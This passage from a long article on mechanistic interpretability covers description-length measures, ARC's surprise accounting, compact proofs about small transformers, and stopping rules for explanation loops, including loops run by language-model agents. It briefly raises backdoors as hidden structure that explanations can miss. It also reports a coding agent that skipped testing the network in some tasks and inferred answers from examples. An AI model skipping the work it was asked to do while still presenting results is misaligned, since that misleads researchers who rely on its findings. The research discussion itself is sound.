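Fel and colleagues decided how much error to allow by degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, until its performance on later tasks dropped. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly dropped as long as 80% of the variance remained, while estimating depth needed about 90%. At both levels, blocks described the activations in fewer bits than an SAE did, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks still used only about three on average. In another image model, a single block represented curves of every orientation, while individual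 neurons and SAE features each covered a narrow range.

### Which description should be short

A short description of a network's activations is not necessarily a short description of how the network works. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for both SAEs and their own method. They divide the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces called subcomponents, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. An account of how the model handles that input consists of a list of those few and the subcomponents themselves.

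Bushnaq and colleagues minimise the length of a description of the parameters in use, but they want a short description of the computation, meaning the non-linear steps that turn an input into an output. The two can differ, because ten subcomponents that act separately are much easier to explain than ten that each change the effect of the others, even though a list of the subcomponents in use has ten entries in both cases. They call their measure a proxy, see no reason to think it is the best one, and say that the field lacks a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

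Short descriptions of single inputs can hide a collapse into a lookup table. Suppose someone invents a separate component for each training example, tunes it to give the right answer, and declares that only this component matters for that example. Each example then needs just one component, but the components together form a lookup table. A two-part code would reveal this because it also counts the bits needed to describe the components.

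Bushnaq and colleagues use a different safeguard, which requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is removed or left in. The lookup table fails this test because components made for other examples interfere with the answer. Their own decomposition only partly passes. They searched for the combination that most changed the model's predictions and measured the change using KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

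They doubt that complete robustness is the right goal. A circuit that affects the output only under extremely rare combinations of changes is, strictly speaking, part of the mechanism, but leaving it out makes the description much shorter and hardly affects its predictions. They also suggest ranking the subcomponents by importance, so that one decomposition could provide a short, rough account or a longer, more accurate one. A reader could then choose a complexity budget without repeating the analysis.

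### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, measures explanations by how much coincidence they leave. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the details of the network that had to be just right for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation. Both are measured in bits.

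The worked example is a circuit with eight binary inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
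| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so 256 of them amount to 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which reduces the surprise to $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits per input. Noticing that the gate is an OR instead of an AND adds 1 bit.

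The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. This pattern covers 15 pairs and raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so joining the two with OR always gives TRUE.

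A better explanation is unlikely, because the author built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation into the bottom half. A random circuit of this form would follow the whole pattern with probability $1/2^{23}$, or about one in 8 million. The 23 bits therefore match the amount of selection that went into the circuit.

If we counted only the bits needed to describe the circuit's outputs, "always TRUE" would be a shorter answer. But it wouldn't explain why this particular circuit behaves that way, which is the question surprise accounting is meant to answer.

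The example also shows that a budget can stop a loop too early. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves 15.08, so the total barely changes. A loop that required each refinement to save at least one bit would stop at 107 and never find the 23-bit explanation.

ARC uses the same measure to decide whether a lookup table can count as an explanation. When a network memorises facts, a table may be the best account of its behaviour. The table is good enough unless another explanation, such as an account of how the network generalises, has a lower total.

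ARC has since assembled *AlgZoo* to test such ideas on recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC presents them as hard cases for anyone trying to understand networks completely. The researchers still use surprise accounting to judge whether they fully understand a model, but for practical purposes they look at how accurately an explanation estimates the model's loss.

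In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a procedure uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The competing method is to run the network on a random sample of inputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a related conjecture that a method using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. By that standard, a copy of the network would presumably earn no credit as an explanation, since it can only be run on samples.

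### Proof length as a budget

A proof about a network can also have a length budget. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. They then set out to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

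Each proof consists of a computation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. Since the computation is much longer than the argument, Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. A network's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

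A second proof uses the network's structure to check far fewer cases. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network with this architecture is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The proof therefore considers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it assumes the worst order for each. They call it cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

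The shortest proofs, called sub-cubic, use the rest of the explanation. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group, because the head attends little to any of them, and assume the worst member of the group is present. Some also replace the table of attention scores with a much simpler one that depends only on the size of each number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
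|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose one quantity is roughly $-y$ and another is roughly $y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always close to zero, but bounding them separately gives a worst case of about $-10$, with $y = 10$ in the first and $y = 0$ in the second. Moving the average of the second quantity into the first cancels the $y$ before the worst case is calculated. This works only if the researcher knows which quantity depends mainly on $y$.

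Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally established lower accuracy, but the tradeoff varied enormously. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the established accuracy by less than five percentage points. Moving from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic proof in the table cuts operations by a further factor of 16 but lowers the established accuracy by 25 points. Operations and accuracy have no common unit, so no calculation can determine where to stop, but few purposes would justify the second reduction on networks this small.

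Faithfulness also mattered when proof length was held fixed. Some of the sub-cubic proofs depend on the simpler table of attention scores, which fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Proofs of the same kind tended to establish higher accuracy for the networks that the table fit better. The quality of the bound can therefore be used to test the explanation without relying on sampled inputs.

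Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting the quantities that must still be computed to complete a proof. The count falls from about $2^{30}$ for brute force to $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof and $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$ for the sub-cubic ones. But the network has only 8,320 parameters, or about $2^{13}$. By this count, the best explanations are far smaller than a table of the network's outputs but not much smaller than the network.

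### Errors without structure

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the small errors that remain after every simplification. A proof has to cover the worst possible combination of these errors. If 100 errors of 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically about 1, but a proof must allow for a total of 10.

In the max-of-four networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. The product has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so simplifying the product loses very little. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix first and avoid the full multiplication. But the worst combination of the separate errors is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so such a proof establishes only a trivial accuracy. Gross and colleagues had to multiply the matrices in full to show that the errors don't combine this way.

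ARC suspects that there is often no short reason why errors in a network don't accumulate. Proving that no pattern exists is much harder than pointing to one. ARC compares this with the digits of $\pi$, which appear to be evenly distributed although nobody has proved it. It concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Under this assumption, the estimate for the 100 errors would be about 1. While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu drafted a heuristic explanation of the same max-of-four model. It follows roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. It came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

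Such an estimate may need revising if someone discovers more structure. That is acceptable for average accuracy but riskier for a safety question, because a backdoor is precisely a connection that nobody has pointed out. ARC hopes to address this by searching thoroughly for structure, including during training.

### The code is a choice

An explanation's length in bits depends on the language used to write it. Suppose another language has a word for a concept that the 90-bit exact rule uses, so the rule takes only 75 bits in that language. Its total falls to 84, below the simpler rule's 89, so the loop should continue to the exact rule after all.

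A standard theorem limits this effect for general-purpose programming languages. The shortest descriptions in two languages can differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This limit is useful for very long descriptions, but a translator can take thousands of bits, far more than the ten-bit difference between the totals in the toy case.

Gauderis and colleagues point out that a code length is the negative logarithm of a probability, so choosing a code amounts to stating in advance which explanations we expect. They see this as a way to build in a preference for interpretable explanations. But a researcher could also adjust the code until a favoured explanation has the lowest total. Fixing the code before the analysis prevents that, and reporting totals under several reasonable codes shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. In the toy case,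 the analyst could number all possible sets of exceptions and send the number of the right set. The 20 exceptions would then take 98 bits instead of 160, and the five would take 34 instead of 40. The totals become 117, 83 and 99 bits, and the 40-bit rule still has the lowest.

### The shortest description is uncomputable

The length of the shortest description of a table of answers is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every table. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all possible tables in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the table far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

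Any description that is short enough meets a complexity budget, even if a shorter one exists. Finding an 89-bit description shows that 89 bits are sufficient, though 60 might be too. The compositional description length is also an upper bound on the shortest description's length. If an analyst finds no description within the budget, a better search might still find one, as in circuit discovery. Restricting the code to rules that always finish running makes an exhaustive search possible in principle, but there are about $6 \times 10^{26}$ messages of 89 bits to check.

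ARC could be confident in its figure of 23 bits because the author knew how the circuit was produced. For trained networks, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Measuring that optimisation for a large model would itself be a research problem.

### Few bits and human understanding

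A short explanation can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require explanations to be independently additive as well as short, meaning that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the results. Without this property, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 features might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features.

They also count the features themselves as the explanation, so the 1,405 bits per token don't include a description of what each feature means. Block-sparse codes save bits but make that description harder to write, because the directions within a block have no fixed individual meaning. Fel and colleagues had to analyze each block further before they could interpret it.

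Counting bits also leaves out computing time, so the training code for a Go network can be a short description of the network but a useless explanation. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computation and are poor models of people, and they point to epiplexity, a newer measure meant for observers with limited computing power. Proof length avoids this particular problem because it counts operations, so a proof that repeated the training would be extremely long.

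Even a proof with $2^{21}$ operations, about two million, is too long for a person to read. But a person can learn from it which simplifications preserve the bound. In one proof, for instance, replacing every row of a matrix with the average row made little difference, which shows that the last number in the input hardly affects that path through the network. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. To test whether a smaller budget leads to better understanding, researchers could ask people to predict a network's answers from accounts of different lengths.

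## Rules for stopping the loop

A stopping rule determines when the loop halts and what the analyst may claim afterwards. An accepted abstraction supports a claim about the network, but a failure reported because time or ideas ran out usually supports a claim only about the search. An analyst who publishes the last abstraction the loop reached as though it had been accepted confuses these two kinds of claim. There are at least five stopping rules, and working systems often combine several.

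### Stop when the question is answered

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses refinement to find which pixels are enough to determine a single prediction by an image classifier. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if, with those pixels fixed, no small change to the others can alter the predicted class. It is minimal if dropping any one pixel makes it insufficient. A small change meant at most 0.01 per pixel for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and 0.001 for the everyday objects in CIFAR-10.

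The standard method starts with every pixel fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each pixel, it uses a verifier to check whether the predicted class could now change, and if so, it fixes the pixel again. A digit image has 784 pixels, so this takes 784 queries on the full network.

The refinement method runs each query on a smaller, abstract network made by merging neurons. This network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout that range, the pixel can stay free. Otherwise, the method tests the counterexample on the original network. If the class changes, the pixel must stay fixed. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and the method enlarges the abstract network by 10% of the original's neurons and repeats the query.

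The paper's toy network has three inputs and three hidden neurons and assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. Inputs outside the explanation can take any value from 0 to 1. A simplified way of merging neurons gives these scores.

| Inputs held fixed | Network checked | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | All three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Sufficient |
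| Third only | All three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
| Third only | Two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Sufficient |

One refinement is enough to show that the third input alone determines the prediction. The loop stops with two neurons still merged because separating them would not change the answer.

On real images, refinement gave smaller explanations within a time limit and took 36% to 56% less time overall.

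| Images | Pixels per image | Time limit | Pixels in explanation at the limit, full network and refinement | Average computation time, full network and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 100 seconds | 409 and 204 | 208 and 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,000 seconds | 449 and 308 | 1,838 and 1,181 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 10,000 seconds | 502 and 231 | 23,504 and 10,235 seconds |

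The method saves time by settling most pixels on small networks. For traffic signs, a query took about 2 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 16 seconds with 90%.

The explanation is sufficient at every stage, so the analyst can stop at any time, though it may still include unnecessary pixels. Running to the end also makes it minimal, but not necessarily the smallest possible. On digits, the average explanation had 153 pixels when the tool first tried to free those that affected the output least, and 231 when it went through the image in order. If either of two patches is enough to guarantee the prediction, the tool keeps whichever it tries to free last, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the other.

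The size of an explanation also depends on how much each pixel may change. Explanations of digits averaged 59 pixels for changes of up to 0.007 and 219 for changes of up to 0.012. For one traffic sign, the tool removed the red ring from the explanation while using the smallest network, and the paper infers that the ring does not seem very important. The proof doesn't support this, because it covers only changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, and painting the ring blue would be a far larger change. The explanation also doesn't describe how the network gets from the remaining pixels to its answer.

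### Details that make a difference

Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this rule. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) holds that a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still implies, or makes very probable, what it explains. For example, if a system settles into the same state from any starting point, the path it took makes no difference to the final state and doesn't belong in the explanation.

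The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the procedure with a broken window. The analyst starts with a full physical account of the impact, then removes each premise, or replaces it with a weaker one, as long as the rest still implies that the window broke. Most of the physical detail drops out because it affects only how the glass shattered. The analyst would have to restore it to explain why the cracks formed a particular pattern.

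By this standard, Li and colleagues were right to stop at three tests in their Boolean task, because the formula the network computes doesn't depend on how it compares two tokens. Someone who wanted to predict the network's mistakes might have to continue.

Weakening the premises can go too far. "A rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than either alternative and still implies that the window broke. Strevens excludes such combinations by requiring an explanation to cover only processes that are close neighbours in fundamental physics. Accounts of networks can have the same fault. "The model finds the name by position or by a pointer" covers more prompts than either mechanism alone but is less informative about any one prompt. Interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent of physics for judging which mechanisms are close enough to combine.

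The philosopher Carl Craver requires more detail. The Hodgkin-Huxley model explains nerve impulses by the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but it does not specify the molecular mechanism behind this, so Craver calls it a "mechanism sketch". Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, and Craver and David Kaplan have defended the mechanistic view against them. Craver denies holding that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that details can be omitted for legitimate practical reasons.

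An analyst could stop refining at the same point under Strevens's view or Craver's, but would describe the result differently. Strevens holds that an account can be complete without the irrelevant details. An account that omits relevant details for convenience is still a sketch on Craver's view, and the analyst should say so.

### Stop when fresh tests find no failure

Verifiers can't handle most questions about large networks, so the analyst has to test the account on a sample. If the account is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. For an error rate of 1%, this probability falls below 5% when

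$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

299 tests without a failure support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This means that an account with an error rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests.

The tests have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with interchange interventions. There are 300 ways to pair up 25 inputs, but these pairs are not independent tests. Suppose 5% of inputs make any swap involving them fail. Then almost 10% of random pairs fail, but there is a 28% chance that the 25 inputs include none of the bad ones, in which case all 300 pairs pass.

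Reusing tests across rounds also makes the calculation invalid. Suppose an account is wrong on 10% of inputs and fails 30 of 299 tests. The analyst adds those 30 inputs to the account as exceptions and runs the same tests again. The account now passes all 299, but it is still wrong on about 10% of new inputs. Most refinements are less crude, but any refinement designed around known failures will tend to do better on those failures than on new inputs. The analyst can use the failures to guide the refinement, but needs a new sample to test the refined account.

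Even with new samples, every round gives a bad account another chance to pass by luck. If each of 20 rounds has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an account, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is up to about 64%. The simplest solution is to divide the allowed 5% among the rounds. With five rounds, each gets 1% and needs 459 tests. With 20 rounds, each gets 0.25% and needs 597, about twice as many as a single check.

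If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, round $r$ can receive a share of

$$\delta_r = \frac{0.05}{r(r+1)}.$$

These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the loop runs. The first round needs 368 tests, the second 477 and the tenth 766. The rule doesn't force the loop to stop, because every round may reveal another failure, so the analyst also needs a limit after which to report that no account passed.

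Passing a random-sampling test limits only the average error on inputs like those sampled. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers dangerous behaviour, 299 random tests will miss it 74% of the time. Two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, also look for pixels that are enough to determine a prediction, but they use sampling instead of proof. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, at most 25% of either method's explanations were provably sufficient on any of the three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because neither method is meant to guarantee that a prediction will withstand every possible change.

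Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. Tests that compare only outputs check only behavioural faithfulness, so they also can't establish which mechanism the model uses.

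### Stop when a refinement gains too little

With a two-part code, the analyst can stop when the next refinement would add more bits to the account than it removes from the corrections. If every refinement must shorten the combined length of the account and corrections by at least one bit, the loop must end, because a total that starts at 179 bits can't shrink 180 times. If the final total is no shorter than the table of answers, the analyst reports a failure.

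ARC's circuit showed that such a rule can halt the loop just before a large gain. The CIFAR-10 results in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* have a similar flat stretch. The researchers refined step by step and also ran the method with abstract networks of fixed sizes, under the same time limit.

| Neurons in the abstract network, as a share of the original | Average pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|
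| 10% | 851 |
| 20% | 806 |
| 30% | 687 |
| 50% | 346 |
| 70% | 312 |
| 90% | 311 |

Suppose an analyst stops when the next larger network would remove fewer than 50 pixels from the explanation. Moving from 10% to 20% removes only 45, so the analyst would stop at 10% with an explanation of 851 pixels and miss the large improvement at 50%. The same rule would work well from 50% onward, because tripling the effort could remove few of the remaining pixels.

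Looking several refinements ahead before stopping reduces this risk but takes more computation, and no fixed number of steps is always enough. Without a two-part code, the analyst also has to decide how much a gain is worth, such as how many seconds to spend removing one pixel. Whatever needed too long a description stays unexplained in the list of exceptions.

### Stop after a fixed number of rounds

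Limiting the number of rounds always makes the loop stop, but reaching the limit is not evidence that the account is right. In 2026, several groups gave the loop to agents, language models that can plan experiments, run them and revise their conclusions. The agents' stopping rules differ.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that explains what activates a single feature or neuron. For each hypothesis, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures and revises them where they are weakest. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, which explains each component of a known circuit by observing it, proposing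 a role and testing that role with an intervention. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does similar work on circuits that human researchers have already explained.

| System | When it stops | What it reports if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | After a fixed budget, such as five rounds, or sooner if the best hypothesis is stable, its average rank barely improves and new controls reveal no more counterexamples | All competing hypotheses, if several have similar support |
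| Khan and colleagues | When a test supports a hypothesis, or after three hypotheses per component | The latest hypothesis, as a tentative explanation |
| Haklay and colleagues | When the agent decides to give a final hypothesis, after 4.5 rounds on average | A final hypothesis |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that refinement usually beat a one-shot explanation, but their win rates don't show that a refined hypothesis is typically better than the original. For each feature, they compared one original hypothesis with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A refined hypothesis ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

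Some refinements were clearly useful. The one-shot explanation of one feature was about technology and troubleshooting, but the system discovered that the feature responded to informal French. Still, passing all 24 tests would be modest evidence. If the prompts were a random sample, it would support an error rate below about 12% at 95% confidence, but an agent's own prompts are not a random sample.

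Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so they could check its answers. Its best score for choosing a component's role from five categories was 79%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its best score for describing the whole task was 83%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing the tests lowered task accuracy for all four language models, by 1 to 14 percentage points.

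HyVE's unresolved cases often came from problems with the experiment. In a sample that human raters checked, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% for Claude. As a result, it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. A report that no hypothesis passed within three rounds could mean that the tests refuted them all or that the code kept crashing. An agent should record which occurred, because the two require different responses.

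Accepted hypotheses can be unreliable too. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words. It tested this by disabling one neuron and checking whether performance dropped, which could not show whether the component combined anything. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude described eight of ten components correctly. Gemini described one correctly and seven incorrectly, often because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes.

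An agent that decides when to stop may skip testing altogether. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the same tasks without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks as well as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of them, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network.

Haklay and colleagues found that their agent did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. One possible reason is that both systems used Claude Opus 4.1, which could recite the published circuit for indirect object identification from memory. To test whether the model relied on memory, they mixed random noise into the experimental results. Performance fell sharply once noise exceeded 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Performance barely changed at lower noise levels,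 perhaps because the model had memorized the answer or could still detect the pattern.

The published explanations are also an imperfect standard. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They therefore tried a test that doesn't need published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were more coherent than random ones, but on average they were less coherent than the experts' on all five tasks.

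Better models may fix many of the coding errors, but a limit on rounds still won't show what another round would have found. Such a limit is useful mainly as a safeguard alongside a rule for accepting hypotheses. HyVE's "tentative" label is good practice as long as it stays attached to the explanation. HyVE's later stages assign a role to every component and summarize the circuit, so readers of the summary need to know which roles never passed a test.

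### Fix the language in advance

The analyst can also set limits in advance on what an account may contain, and report failure if no account within them works. In verification, Jhala and McMillan restricted predicates to a finite language and moved to a larger one when it contained no proof. Under a stricter rule, the analyst would stop and report that the language contains no proof.

Such a failure can be informative. Suppose an analyst will consider only accounts that compute a network's yes-or-no answer from three true-or-false tests on the input. The tests have eight possible combinations of results, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such accounts. The analyst could try them all, but often doesn't need to. If two inputs give the same results on all three tests but the network gives them different answers, no account can match the network on both.

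The analyst can also calculate the lowest error rate possible in the language. If the network answers yes to 70% of the inputs with a given combination of results and no to the other 30%, any account in the language must be wrong on at least 30% of them. The lowest possible error rate is the average of these minimum errors over the eight combinations, weighted by how common each one is. If that is 12% and the threshold is 5%, the analyst can report that the three tests are not enough, because no search could find an account that meets the threshold.

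Most languages for describing networks are too large to search in full. If an analyst allows only linear alignment maps and finds none that works by gradient descent, a suitable linear map may still exist.

Ordinary English has the opposite problem, because an agent can always add another qualification and never has to report that its vocabulary is inadequate. One feature in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study began with an explanation about medical research terms. After two rounds, the explanation had become "Pharmacology and geometry terms with complex noun phrases and Spanish morphology", which ranked below the original. The system did flag this feature as having more than one meaning, because separate explanations about code and medical research had similar support.

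A short list of permitted answers doesn't solve this by itself. HyVE has only five role categories, which Khan and colleagues withhold until the agent has finished testing its hypotheses so that they don't restrict its reasoning. The agent then chooses the closest category, even if none fits well. To report that the categories are inadequate, it would need the option to answer that none of them fits.

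Extending the language after a failure is reasonable, but it starts a new search, which needs new tests and its own share of the allowed error. We don't yet know whether such extensions can eventually succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. A failure in one language doesn't refute this conjecture, since people can learn new concepts. Repeated failures in much richer languages, after thorough searches, would be evidence against it.
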